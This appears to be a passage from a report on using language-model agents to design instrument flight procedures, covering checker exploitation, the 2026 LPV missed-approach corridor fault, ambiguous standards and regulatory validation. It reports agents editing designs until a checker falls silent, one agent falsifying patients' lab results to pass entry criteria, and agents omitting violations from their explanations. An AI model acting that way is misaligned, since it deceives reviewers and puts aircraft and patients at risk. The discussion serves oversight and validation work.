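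Feedback creates a different problem, because a checker with fixed rules misses the same violations each time. An agent that keeps editing until the error messages stop will fix the violations the checker can detect and leave the rest. For example, if the checker tests the terrain only every 500 m along the route, an agent might shift the track until a narrow ridge falls between two test points. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since any edit that removes the error message ends the loop.

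Chen and colleagues measured how many errors this sort of sampling can miss. They compared 157 faulty industrial controller programs with correct versions after every cycle, in which the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Checking only every fifth cycle would have missed 34 of the faults (22%), and checking only the final output would have missed 98 (62%). In one program, a reset removed the evidence of an error two cycles after the error appeared.

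Agents sometimes exploit a check more directly. In tests by Li and colleagues, one agent changed patients' lab results so that the patients would meet a trial's entry criteria.

Better models may also be harder to check. Iyengar tested programs from 17 models with a basic set of tests and a more thorough one. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are harder to catch. If an upgrade halved an agent's violations from 10% to 5% but raised the checker's miss rate from 1% to 5%, the share of bad designs among those accepted would rise from 0.11% to 0.26%. An authority should therefore remeasure the miss rate whenever it changes the model.

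### Making the checker harder to exploit

One reply to the objection is to hide some tests from the model that writes the code. Chen and colleagues did this by having a model write tests in a separate conversation before any code existed. The system used these tests to choose among several candidate programs. About 17% of the chosen programs then failed a comparison with reference programs that had stayed hidden until the choice was made, and the tests alone would not have shown how many errors remained.

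A held-out test for flight procedures could use a finer terrain grid or a separate set of obstacle calculations. The test loses much of its value if the agent sees the result and tries again, because it then becomes part of the design loop. A design that fails should go to a person, and the authority should record the failure as evidence of a gap in the first checker.

Another remedy is to add a second, independent checker. If two checkers each miss 1% of violations independently, they both miss only 0.01%, and the bad share of accepted designs falls from 0.11% to about 0.001%. If half the violations that get past one checker also get past the other, the share falls only to 0.06%. A checker that works differently is therefore more useful than another version of the same one. *SemaPLC* (2026), also on industrial control code, compares inspecting the program's text with testing the running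 program. The earlier method that scored highest on inspection scored lowest when the programs ran. In the paper's own system, running the code improved results by 10.4 points over reviewing the specification and compiling alone.

Limiting retries is the easiest protection to add, and it need not reduce performance much. Chen and colleagues found no improvement beyond five candidate programs, although generating eight used 38.8% more tokens. For flight procedures, the limit should apply to the whole request, or a user could restart the agent until something passed. The system should also report the number of attempts with the design, so the human reviewer knows whether it complied at once or after several rejections.

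The held-out test and the second tool must apply the same standard as the first checker. A US tool such as TARGETS can reject a climb that ICAO's criteria permit, so it could disagree with a checker that uses ICAO's criteria without either program being wrong.

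## What if the standard is ambiguous or wrong?

Even if an agent and a checker both apply Doc 8168 perfectly, the resulting procedure can have too little protection, because the standard itself can be wrong. In 2026 ICAO announced such a fault in criteria that designers had already used for approaches across Europe.

### A corridor too narrow for some aircraft

The fault concerns LPV approaches, which rely on a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS). In an SBAS, ground stations measure errors in satellite positioning signals, and satellites broadcast corrections to aircraft. After a March meeting of the expert panel that maintains the criteria, ICAO sent States a bulletin on 29 April 2026 asking them to reassess all their SBAS approaches. ICAO's *Report of the Instrument Flight Procedure Panel Activities* (2026) reproduces the bulletin.

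The problem is in the missed approach, the climb that follows if the pilots can't land. For the straight final part of this climb, Doc 8168 sets a protection area that extends 0.95 nautical miles (1.76 km) to each side of the track. *Inadequate Protection of SBAS-Based Instrument Approach Procedures* (2026), a safety directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that this width is based on the assumption that the aircraft meets a navigation standard called RNP 0.3, which means staying within 0.3 nautical miles of the track at least 95% of the time.

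DO-229, the standard for the receivers, requires RNP 0.3 only if the missed approach starts within 3° of the final approach course and the aircraft's navigation database stores the first leg as a straight track to a waypoint. Otherwise, some receivers revert to a tolerance of 1.0 nautical mile at the missed approach point. The cockpit display then becomes less sensitive, and the receiver warns the crew only about larger errors.

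Tembo (2025), in *ICAO Instrument Flight Procedures Panel (IFPP)*, a report on the same panel for IFATCA, gives the traditional formula for such widths:

half-width = 1.5 × navigation error + fixed buffer

With an error of 0.3 and a buffer of 0.5, the result is 0.95 nautical miles, the figure in Doc 8168. Raising the error to 1.0 gives 2.00 nautical miles, the figure EASA now offers designers as a replacement. This increases the area of each kilometre of corridor at full width from 3.5 km² to 7.4 km².

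For example, the designer doesn't assess a mast 1.5 nautical miles from the track, because the corridor extends only 0.95 nautical miles to each side. But the mast should be assessed for an aircraft whose receiver has reverted to the wider tolerance. Such an aircraft could be 1.0 nautical mile off track, still within its tolerance, and already about 90 m outside the protection area.

Satellite positions are usually much more accurate than the tolerance, so most aircraft would have stayed well inside the corridor. Neither ICAO's bulletin nor EASA's directive mentions an accident, but some aircraft lacked the protection that the criteria were supposed to guarantee.

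The assumption about receivers may soon matter more. According to Tembo, the panel has agreed to replace the buffer with a larger multiplier of the error, 2.5 for tolerances below 1.0 nautical mile and 2.0 for the rest. An RNP 0.3 corridor would then narrow to 0.75 nautical miles, and the corridor for a tolerance of 1.0 would stay at 2.00.

### What the authorities did

The quickest remedy is to raise the obstacle clearance height. An aircraft that starts its climb higher has more room over obstacles to the side. Most LPV charts also list higher values for less precise guidance, either LNAV/VNAV (lateral and vertical) or LNAV (lateral only). ICAO asked States to raise the LPV value to the LNAV/VNAV value where the chart had one, and otherwise to the LNAV value. If the chart had only an LPV value, the State was to restrict the procedure until someone re-evaluated it.

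An order from Germany's air navigation regulator, the Bundesaufsichtsamt für Flugsicherung (2026), lists obstacle clearance heights for the slowest aircraft on one approach of 250 feet with LPV, 324 feet with LNAV/VNAV and 450 feet with LNAV. Raising the LPV height to the LNAV/VNAV height would add 74 feet, enough to make the approach unusable on some days of low cloud.

EASA's directive took effect on 20 August and binds only the organisations that EASA supervises directly. Air traffic service providers among them had 56 days to assess the risk and act on it, or to protect every affected approach without an assessment. National authorities received EASA's information bulletin of the same title (2026), which only makes recommendations. The directive describes a safety problem urgent enough to skip full consultation, while the bulletin describes a concern that doesn't by itself warrant a general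 directive. Their different legal bases may explain some of the contrast, but a designer's obligations evidently depended on who supervised the designer as well as on the procedure's geometry.

States responded differently. OpsGroup, a flight information service for aircraft operators, reports that Germany suspended LPV at nearly every airport OpsGroup checked, then restored it about a day later with higher minimum heights. Amsterdam, Groningen and several airports in Belgium, Austria and Croatia also kept LPV but raised the minimum heights. Dublin, Salzburg and Innsbruck restricted particular procedures or runways.

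Norway restricted the aircraft instead of changing the corridor. Since 1 October, aircraft operators have needed special approval to use LPV on 29 listed procedures, according to *Restrictions in use of LPV procedures and minima lines* (2026), a notice from the country's airport operator, Avinor. To get approval, they must prove to the Norwegian authority that their equipment keeps to RNP 0.3 in the first part of the missed approach. Six of the 29 procedures offer only LPV, so operators without approval can't fly them.

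The United States didn't have to change anything. The FAA told OpsGroup that under TERPS, the obstacle surfaces for the start of an LPV missed approach already allow for the change to 1.0 nautical mile. The FAA also considers this a problem of procedure construction, not avionics. But the fault was a mismatch between the two, and Norway's response shows that an authority can fix it either by protecting more airspace or by admitting only aircraft that fit the existing corridor.

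*LPV-Anflüge sollen wieder niedrigere Minima bekommen* (Boese, 2026), a German news report from 24 November, says that Germany's air navigation service is recalculating the missed approaches with criteria for the instrument landing system. It started with Speyer, which had been without LPV approaches since the spring, and the remaining airports will take several months. A permanent correction will take longer, because the German regulator expects the new ICAO criteria for LPV to take several years.

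### The same fault in every kind of design

Before the bulletin, a trained designer who followed Doc 8168 would have drawn the 0.95-mile corridor and ignored the mast at 1.5 nautical miles. A design agent that had the full text and obeyed it would have done the same. So would a checker, because its test for whether an obstacle is in the corridor would be

y ≤ 0.95

where y is the distance from the track in nautical miles. The mast fails this test, so the program never compares its height with anything. A mathematical proof that the program matches the standard would have confirmed the result.

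An optimiser might have made things worse. Andrić and colleagues' program favours a low obstacle clearance height. If a mast at 0.9 nautical miles raises that height, a search of this kind can lower it by moving the track until the mast lies just outside the corridor. It would therefore tend to leave obstacles in the strip between 0.95 and 2.00 nautical miles, where the missing protection matters most. Human designers do this too, but they may leave some room to spare.

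Comparing the standard with the American criteria could have revealed the fault. ICAO and FAA calculations often differ harmlessly, as they do for the 230 m hill, so a disagreement proves little, but it gives an expert a reason to ask why one body protects more airspace than the other. More checkers built from the same text would not have helped, however independent their programmers were. The flight check probably wouldn't have either, because a single aircraft on a single day normally stays close to the track whatever its receiver's tolerance.

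A design can therefore comply with the written criteria without being safe, meaning that the risk to real aircraft is acceptably low. An LPV approach could be an example. The reverse is also possible, since an aircraft climbing at the standard gradient would miss the 230 m hill but break the clearance rule. Criteria are a good guide to safety only while their assumptions about aircraft, crews and equipment hold.

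An authority can correct a fault more easily in code than in text. In code, a programmer changes 0.95 to 2.00 and reruns every LPV procedure, and the program lists the ones that now fail. For the same change in tolerance, one of EASA's three options for designers rewords three clauses of Doc 8168 and disapplies a column in each of two tables. The published standard still contains the old figures, so an agent that searches it will find 0.95 nautical miles unless somebody has also put the directive in its document store. A design with that corridor would then match Doc 8168 but break the directive.

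The options aren't equivalent, either. Under another option, the LPV clauses stay the same, but the designer also evaluates certain approaches against a second set of criteria and publishes the higher result. Two designers could both comply with the standard yet publish different heights for the same runway because they followed different options.

### What validators should do about ambiguities

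Ambiguous clauses are a more common problem than wrong ones. ICAO's *Quality Assurance Manual for Flight Procedure Design* (2010) covers the validation of design software, and its section on ambiguities in the reference material (2.8) is two sentences long. In it, ICAO recognises that validation may reveal ambiguities in PANS-OPS and tells validators to report any problem they attribute to one.

The instruction uses "should", which in this manual marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The section doesn't specify which reading the software ought to follow until ICAO answers. ICAO requires the validation report to name the criteria and the latest amendment considered, and to record any limits on a function, so a careful validator could note the chosen reading there.

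The manual's tests compare the program's results with a hand calculation or with another validated tool. They aren't designed to find faults in the criteria. If the person and both programs apply the same reading of a clause, the results match, and nobody learns that a second reading exists. For a fault like the one in LPV approaches, all three would produce the same wrong width.

### One word, two readings

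Professionals have misread ambiguous guidance on cold weather. In very cold air an aircraft is lower than its altimeter indicates, so the crew has to add a correction to published altitudes. According to Tembo, the wording in PANS-OPS applied this correction to "any procedure altitude", which can mean every altitude on the chart or only those that need it.

Suppose an approach has two published altitudes, and the cold puts the aircraft 300 feet too low at the first and 200 feet too low at the second (the figures are invented):

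| | First altitude | Second altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 5,000 ft | 3,000 ft |
| Lowest altitude with the required clearance | 4,000 ft | 2,900 ft |
| True altitude in the cold | 4,700 ft | 2,800 ft |
| Correct it, if "any" means every? | Yes | Yes |
| Correct it, if "any" means whichever needs it? | No | Yes |

Both readings protect the aircraft at the second altitude, but the narrower one works only if someone knows the lowest safe altitude, which charts don't always show. A person who took "any" as permission to choose might correct neither altitude and fly 100 feet too low.

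Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, proposed changing the word to "all". The panel also agreed that no correction is needed where the altitude still provides the minimum clearance. Together, the two changes again require correcting only the second altitude in the example. An agent that retrieved the new wording without the exception would correct both altitudes.

A text encoding leaves the word "any" for the model to interpret, and the model may interpret it differently from one run to the next. Different models may also disagree, as they did when Vernie and Grabmair had them interpret a disputed exception in the EU's AI Act. A reviewer may notice the different interpretations if the model explains its reasoning, but is less likely to if it returns only a list of altitudes, because both answers can look plausible.

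With an objective function, the programmer decides in advance how to interpret the standard. Leaving that choice to the optimiser would be a mistake because higher altitudes usually make a route score worse, so the program would correct as few altitudes as possible. It would correct none if the clearance constraint used the altimeter's reading instead of the true altitude.

Whoever encodes the standard formally must choose between "for every altitude" and "for every altitude that is too low in the cold". The program then applies the same choice to every design. This is an advantage if the choice was right, but users of the program no longer see that the standard was ambiguous. If two teams worked separately and chose different readings, a solver comparing their programs would find the 5,000-foot altitude, which one program corrects and the other doesn't. A validator could then send ICAO that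 specific case instead of a general complaint about the wording.

### Could a language model notice that a standard is wrong?

A possible advantage of language models over the other methods is that they could in principle flag a rule that looks wrong or a case the standard doesn't cover. An optimiser or a checker contains only what a programmer put into it, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of other text about aircraft, radio equipment and accidents.

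The evidence is better for some faults than for others. The best model in the road-sign tests by Azad and colleagues correctly handled nearly every question that couldn't be answered from the manual, so current models can often recognise when a text doesn't cover a question. Models should also be able to spot contradictions within a standard. Doc 8168's two figures for the helicopter climb gradient are two pages apart, and a model with both pages in its prompt needs no outside knowledge to see that they conflict.

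The LPV fault was harder to find because each document was consistent by itself. Finding it meant comparing the corridor in Doc 8168 with the receiver behaviour in DO-229. A current model might well find the fault if someone gave it both documents and asked what tolerance each implies after the missed approach point. But someone has to think to ask, and a person designing an approach has little reason to open a receiver standard. AutoFPDesigner's prompts contained nothing about avionics, so its agents had nothing to compare.

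Tests of rule-following can't settle how a model handles an ambiguous or wrong standard, because most of them treat the given rules as correct. Some would penalise a model for objecting. For example, one air traffic control prompt in the study by Ghazanfari and colleagues contradicts itself, and a reply that pointed this out would have scored badly for not resembling the real controller's words. The LPV case is no longer a fair test either, because ICAO's bulletin and the news about it are public, so the answer may be in a recent model's training data.

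A better experiment would plant faults in a copy of a standard, for example by altering a width or deleting an exception, and ask the model to review it. The experiment would have to count false alarms as well as faults found. Suppose a standard has 1,000 clauses, of which five are faulty, and the model flags 80% of the faulty clauses and 5% of the sound ones. It would give about 54 warnings, four of them correct. An expert could reasonably check 54 warnings once for each new edition of Doc 8168, but not for each design.

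### Should an agent be free to depart from the text?

Letting an agent act on its own judgement when it notices a fault in the standard would undermine the purpose of giving it rules. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agent that altered patients' lab results presented the change as a correction. An agent with permission to correct mistakes in the standard could likewise dismiss the 75 m minimum clearance after a turn as a mistake, and the incentive to do so would be strongest at airports where the minimum is hardest to meet. Its compliance rate would then depend on its own assessment of the criteria, and a reviewer couldn't predict which clauses it would follow.

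A completely obedient agent would have reproduced the LPV fault indefinitely. But because the criteria mostly set minimums, an agent that suspected the corridor was too narrow could have acted on that suspicion without breaking any rule. It could have assessed obstacles out to 2.00 nautical miles, published a higher obstacle clearance height and explained why. A sensible rule would let agents add protection if they give a reason, but never reduce it.

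Even that freedom needs a limit, because extra protection raises the height at which crews must give up an approach, or requires climbs that heavy aircraft can't fly. An agent that added protection for every vague doubt would produce procedures of little use to anyone. Germany's blanket suspension, the most cautious response available, lasted about a day.

People should make any decision to reduce protection. ICAO's manual describes design tools that let a designer depart from some criteria under a dispensation. An agent could draft a dispensation request that identifies the clause, the suspected fault and the effect on the route, and keep designing to the published text until the authority replied. Norway already handles its LPV restrictions similarly. An operator that believes its aircraft doesn't need the extra protection submits evidence and waits for approval before flying the procedure.

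## What must a regulator be shown today?

Each State is responsible for the flight procedures published in its territory, even when a private company or another State designs them. No rule on flight procedure design appears to mention language models, but the existing rules on design software are broad enough to cover them. Regulators are drafting separate rules for AI in aviation, most of which don't yet apply to design tools.

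Authorities currently assess the design organisation, its tools, and each finished procedure. A design agent fits this system best if it produces drafts that validated software and a second designer then check in full. Validating the agent itself would be much harder, because ICAO's tests rely on a program giving the same answer every time.

### ICAO's quality manual

ICAO gives guidance on all of this in Doc 9906, the *Quality Assurance Manual for Flight Procedure Design*. Aircraft used to follow signals from radio beacons, but with area navigation they follow coordinates stored in a database. ICAO warns that even small errors in that data can have catastrophic results.

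Volume 1 describes a quality system for the whole process, including how to obtain source data, what designers should document and how others should verify the work. Volume 3 covers design software, and Volume 5 covers the validation of individual procedures. The volumes are guidance, so a State may use other methods. A State may also delegate the validation, but ICAO still holds the State responsible for the procedures it publishes.

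### European and American rules

The European Union requires flight procedure design providers to be certified under Regulation 2017/373, which covers air traffic services and related work. The rules for these providers, in an annex called Part-FPD, took effect on 27 January 2022. They apply to any organisation that designs and documents procedures, validates them, or does both, according to slides from Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency. CANSO's *MovingDot certified as flight procedure design service provider* (2022) describes how the Dutch company updated all its documentation and processes to get certified, using Volume 1 of ICAO's manual as a model.

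National authorities still set the design criteria. Luxembourg, for example, did so with DAC's *Instruction 2025-02* (2025), which has a single article.

Part-FPD requires the provider to identify each tool, control its configuration (track exactly which version is in use) and qualify it "where necessary". EASA's *Flight Procedure Design Providers* (2026), a safety bulletin, reminds providers of this duty. The newest guidance listed on EASA's *Part-FPD* page dates from July 2020, four years before AutoFPDesigner, so it can't have addressed when an agent needs qualification.

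EASA's *FAQ n.139828* (2024) confirms that the EU's conformity assessment scheme for air traffic equipment doesn't cover equipment for procedure design. A vendor therefore couldn't get a design agent approved under that scheme, and each provider would have to satisfy its own authority that the tool was fit for use.

Adopting an agent might also count as a change to the provider's "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment. The provider would then need a documented argument that its service will behave only as specified, which is a demanding standard when the agent's output can vary between runs.

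The FAA combines roles that are separate in much of Europe. It writes the criteria, owns TARGETS and publishes the country's standard procedures as federal regulations. Its Order 8260.19 sets out how staff develop, document and process those procedures. The closest American equivalent to ICAO's software validation is probably an internal FAA agreement that the agency's central calculation program must match the intent of the criteria. A company that submitted an agent's design would presumably face the same software checks and review by a second specialist as anyone else.

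### How ICAO tests a design tool

ICAO defines a procedure design tool as any numerical automation system that provides calculations, designs or layouts for procedure design. The definition covers spreadsheet formulas, so it almost certainly covers a design agent. States must ensure that any automation a designer uses has been validated.

ICAO's manual covers only validation, which is weaker than certification. A tool is validated when it has met the standard in a series of tests that cover its most significant uses. To be certified, it would have to meet the standard in every study it could carry out, and the certifier would have to examine its development from the start.

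The tests run from small parts to complete designs:

1. The developer lists the constants and parameters in the tool, such as clearances and bank angles, and the tester compares them with the standard.
2. The tester checks basic calculations, including true airspeed, turn radius and the effect of wind in a turn.
3. The tester runs realistic examples of each type of design and compares the results with a manual design or with the output of an independent tool that has already passed validation.
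4. Experts in procedure design examine every difference and decide whether to accept it.

Some differences between the tool's design and the manual design are harmless. For example, 300 m is 984 feet to the nearest foot, but Doc 8168 rounds it to 1,000 feet, so two correct calculations of the same clearance can differ by 16 feet. A difference is acceptable if the tool's design gives at least as much protection as the manual one, or if the experts consider the difference minor.

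The tests should cover the full range of operating conditions, to expose faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. At least some should take place where the designers work. For each test, the tester records the paragraph of the standard, the inputs and the most significant obstacles, with their coordinates, altitudes and required clearances.

ICAO also distinguishes between aiding tools and expert tools. An aiding tool helps with drawing and arithmetic and relies on the designer's expertise, so its validation can be less extensive. An expert tool applies most of the criteria itself, and ICAO considers its validation vital because even an expert designer might not notice an error.

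A design agent doesn't fit well as either an expert tool or an aiding tool. It automates as much as an expert tool, but a text encoding of the criteria contains no tested model of them. If the agent chooses the route and calculates the altitudes, the reason for testing expert tools thoroughly applies to it at least as strongly. This holds even if a vendor calls it an assistant, which might suggest the lighter validation meant for aiding tools.

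### A faulty tool that reached the charts

Even errors in conventional software can get through this system. In 2025 the Dutch aviation authority issued a safety directive about FPDAM, a design program used by a provider it supervised. Version 10.10.2.152 could miscalculate the minimum heights for the final part of non-precision approaches, which give pilots no electronic guidance on their descent. According to EASA (2025), the provider's published heights might therefore be too low to guarantee clearance from obstacles. In an earlier version of its own directive, EASA (2025) acknowledged a collision risk that needed urgent attention.

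In May 2026, EASA suggested that over-reliance on automation may have been a cause. It recommended that providers validate their tools before use, look for errors the tools have already produced, and identify the affected charts. It also recommended that independent reviewers check each design for errors caused by tools. These recommendations are not mandatory. EASA doesn't explain how the wrong values passed review, but a reviewer who only reran FPDAM would have got the same wrong height.

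The fault was at least tied to a named program and version, so other countries could check whether it affected them. Avinor's *Information regarding EASA Safety Directive 2025-02 on Flight Procedure Design software* (2025) reports that Norway had no published procedures made with the tool. To trace a similar fault in a design agent, a provider would need to know which model, prompt, document store and supporting programs produced each design.

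### When the tool is a language model

ICAO's first test is hard to apply to an agent. A programmer can list every constant in a conventional tool, but an agent may use numbers from its training as well as those in its prompt and documents. If the prompt omits the aircraft's speed, for instance, the agent may fill in a typical value that appears on no list. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping all the constants in ordinary software and requiring the agent to call it.

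The second problem is that the same inputs can produce different outputs. Suppose an agent gives the correct 3.7% climb over the 230 m hill 95% of the time and 3.6% otherwise. If it has the same error rate on each of 20 examples and the tester runs each one once, it will pass all 20 about 36% of the time, so it could fail validation one day and pass the next without any change to the agent. The tester would have to repeat each example and report a failure rate.

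Even deciding what counts as the same input is difficult, because two designers may ask for the same departure in different words, and the wording can affect the result. A validation report for an agent would need to include the full prompt and any retrieved passages, and the tests would need to cover rephrased requests.

A tester can check an agent's calculations against a manual design, but not its choice of route. Once the route is fixed, the criteria largely determine its protection area, so the tester can compare two drawings of it. But if the request specifies only runway 02R and LUVEN, many routes may comply, and two experts would probably draw different ones. Zhu and colleagues compared one of AutoFPDesigner's routes with the published departure, but how closely the two match doesn't establish whether the agent's route complies. The tester should instead work out by hand what the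 criteria require for the route the agent chose. A validated checker could do the same for thousands of routes.

A third difficulty is that the parts of an agent don't work independently. ICAO lets testers validate a tool function by function, which suits the parts of AutoFPDesigner that calculate coordinates and draw protection areas. But AutoFPDesigner has no separate function that applies the 15-degree limit, and the model's response to that limit depends on everything else in its prompt.

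Testing the agents separately isn't enough either. In Zhu and colleagues' hallucination tests, the two fine-tuned agents made errors only when they ran with the others, so both would have passed if tested alone.

### When validation expires

ICAO gives three reasons to revalidate a tool: a change to the criteria that affects its functions, a new version with new or altered functions, and a change to the surrounding software, such as the operating system, that an evaluation shows to be significant. With conventional software, the tester can often limit the new tests to the functions that changed.

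A new language model can change every response, so testing only part of the agent is hard to justify. A new clause in the document store may also affect answers about old clauses, because retrieved text that looks relevant can distract the model, as it did in Ju and Lee's experiment.

Many agents use a model that runs on its developer's computers, and the developer may change it without telling the design provider. ICAO accepts that some updates to the software surrounding a design tool are undocumented and cannot be evaluated. This is reasonable for an operating system, which seldom affects a clearance calculation. But if an authority also treated the language model as surrounding software, an update could change the agent's designs without triggering new tests. The authority should count the model as part of the tool, and require either a fixed version or a copy that the design provider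 runs itself.

States must review procedures at least every five years, and the fixed model version used for the original design may no longer be available by then. If the design record contains the calculations as well as the model's name, a reviewer can still check the design without rerunning the agent.

### Validating each procedure

Every procedure still needs validation, even when it was made with a validated tool. Under Volume 5, ICAO requires ground validation for each new procedure and each amendment. First, a designer who did not draw the procedure reviews it. People who understand how crews will fly it then examine its effect on flight operations and decide whether it needs testing in a simulator or an aircraft.

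The package submitted to the regulator must include a chart, the altitudes, the relevant obstacles and a list of any deviations from the criteria. AutoFPDesigner's agents produce waypoints without altitudes, so a person would have to do a good deal of design work before the review could start.

ICAO allows the reviewing designer either to recalculate every element or to make selected checks. If a design requires 100 rule applications and contains one error, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 20% chance of finding it. With human drafts, an experienced reviewer can concentrate on the steps where designers usually make mistakes. Nobody yet has comparable experience with an agent's drafts, and an agent may make mistakes in steps that a person would rarely get wrong.

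ICAO requires flight validation in several cases, including when a procedure deviates from the criteria, differs significantly from existing procedures, or relies on obstacle data that nobody can confirm by other means. The validation can take place in a simulator, an aircraft or both. An evaluation in an aircraft is mandatory if nobody has assessed the runway or other landing site in flight for instrument operations, or if the State requires one. An agent that imitates published routes could produce a faulty design that looks too similar to existing procedures to trigger flight validation for novelty.

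Even flying a procedure in an aircraft may not reveal a shortfall in obstacle clearance. An aircraft climbing at the standard 3.3% would still miss the 230 m hill, and the crew might notice nothing unusual. A simulator is even less suitable, and ICAO forbids its use for obstacle assessment. When Huang and colleagues flew two of their designs in a simulator, they obtained evidence that an aircraft could follow the routes, but a State could not use that evidence to show obstacle clearance.

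### EASA's proposed AI rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

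EASA's rulemaking on AI will probably cover procedure design. The plan for it, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, includes Regulation 2017/373 among the regulations to amend, but doesn't mention procedure design separately. No draft rule for procedure design appears to exist yet.

The first proposal also leaves out language models, the kind of AI that a design agent uses. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Generative AI, including language models, will not be covered until a later extension.

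In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper, which it describes as extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention language models, though an unofficial summary by mefby includes them in the draft's scope. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, appear to class language models as "hybrid AI", which combines machine learning with logic-based methods. The slides also show separate work on AI-based tools, which may matter more for design agents than the rules for cockpit systems.

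A concept paper can affect certification even though it isn't law. In 2023, EASA was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Those papers covered systems that support users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

### Automation levels and the need for qualification

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, sets out four levels of AI:

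| Level | Role of the AI | A possible example in procedure design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts obstacle surveys for storage |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Finds clauses and suggests a route |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight | Chooses waypoints while a designer watches |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Completes a design and sends it for publication |

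The examples do not come from EASA. AutoFPDesigner probably belongs at Level 2, because it selects waypoints itself and lets a user correct them. But the levels make most sense for live operations, where a controller may have seconds to override a bad instruction. In procedure design, an agent could work overnight without supervision, and someone could still have weeks to check the result.

The same EASA discussion paper has a more useful test for design tools. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check. A design provider can't treat a position in a discussion paper as a legal exemption. ICAO also requires automation to be validated, however carefully a person reviews the result.

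The distinction still matters a great deal, because a language model would be hard to qualify. EASA's approach to AI assurance requires evidence of how developers selected and labelled the training data and whether it represents the intended use. EASA argues that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and process that produced it. Zhu and colleagues could document the 40 or so departures used for fine-tuning, but not the vast body of text on which OpenAI trained the underlying model.

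The developer must also define the conditions in which the system has to work, known as the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition also guides the collection of training data. For AutoFPDesigner, the tested domain would be straight departures at Shuangliu and Jiangbei. An authority could reasonably refuse to let it design an approach in the mountains, however well it scored at those airports.

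A provider that fully verifies the agent's output doesn't need to explain the model's training. It could use the agent to propose designs and conventional software to check them. The software gives repeatable answers and has a list of constants, so ICAO's existing tests suit it. The most important evidence is then which parts of a design the software checks. If it doesn't check the missed approach or the minimum distance between turns, a person has to verify those parts of every design. Otherwise, the provider is relying on the agent for them.

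### The FAA, industry standards and the EU AI Act

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a set of requirements, and it concentrates on aircraft and their operation. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. An agent built on a fixed model would count as learned AI. But if the model's developer could replace the model without notice, the design provider would have much the same problem as with learning AI, because past tests might no longer apply to the agent.

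The FAA also wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and warns against treating AI as a person. Responsibility remains with the people who design and use a system. In flight procedure design, an agent could start by drafting procedures for airports on flat land, or searching existing procedures for possible errors, before it designs a departure among mountains.

Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers models that developers train before use and then leave unchanged, whether in aircraft or ground equipment. Office software for procedure design doesn't clearly fall within that scope. The standard also relies on controlled training data, so it offers little help to a company that buys access to a general-purpose language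 model.

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, mostly leaves aviation safety to aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the basic EU aviation regulation so that new rules on AI in certain areas must take account of the act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response. Article 108 concerns AI used as a safety component, and it is debatable whether that term includes a tool that finishes its work before any aircraft takes off.

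| Rule or document | Status | Does it reach ground-based design tools? |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Doc 9906, Volume 3 | Guidance since 2010 | Yes, including spreadsheets |
| EU Part-FPD | In force for design providers since January 2022 | Yes, through the provider that uses the tool |
| EU conformity assessment for air traffic equipment | In force | No |
| EASA's AI proposal of November 2025 | Comments closed; responses pending in September 2026 | Not yet; a second proposal may extend it |
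| EASA's concept paper of June 2026 | Consultation draft | Possibly as guidance, with no binding force |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Plan published in 2024 | Not directly; it concentrates on aircraft and operations |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Joint industry project | Covers some ground equipment; unclear for design tools |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties phased in | Only through aviation rules, and the scope is unclear |

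### What a reviewer must be able to see

If an authority accepts an agent because people verify its output, the evidence must include how well they verify it. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who approves a finished chart without seeing the underlying data can check its appearance but not its obstacle clearance.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has raised a similar concern about AI in general and wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its objection to "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track. A design agent can leave a clear record of its inputs and calculations, although nobody can fully trace the processing inside the model.

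For each design, a reviewer would need at least:

- The request, the obstacle and terrain data, and the source and date of each dataset.
- The edition of the standard and the clauses that the agent received.
- The controlling obstacle for each segment, with its position, height and required clearance.
- The output of every calculation and check, recorded by the software that performed it.
- Any rejected routes, and the number of attempts before the design passed.
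- The versions of the model, prompt, checker and other tools.

The agent's written explanation can help a reviewer find the right calculation, but it shouldn't replace the record. Agents may omit their violations from the explanation, as they often did in Lee and colleagues' tests.

### How well do people catch automated errors?

People often rely on a computer instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

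Both kinds of error could affect a procedure review. If an agent leaves out the 75 m minimum clearance after a turn, the reviewer may not think of it because nothing in the draft points to it. If the agent proposes a climb gradient of 3.6%, the reviewer may accept the figure even though the same package contains the correct obstacle data.

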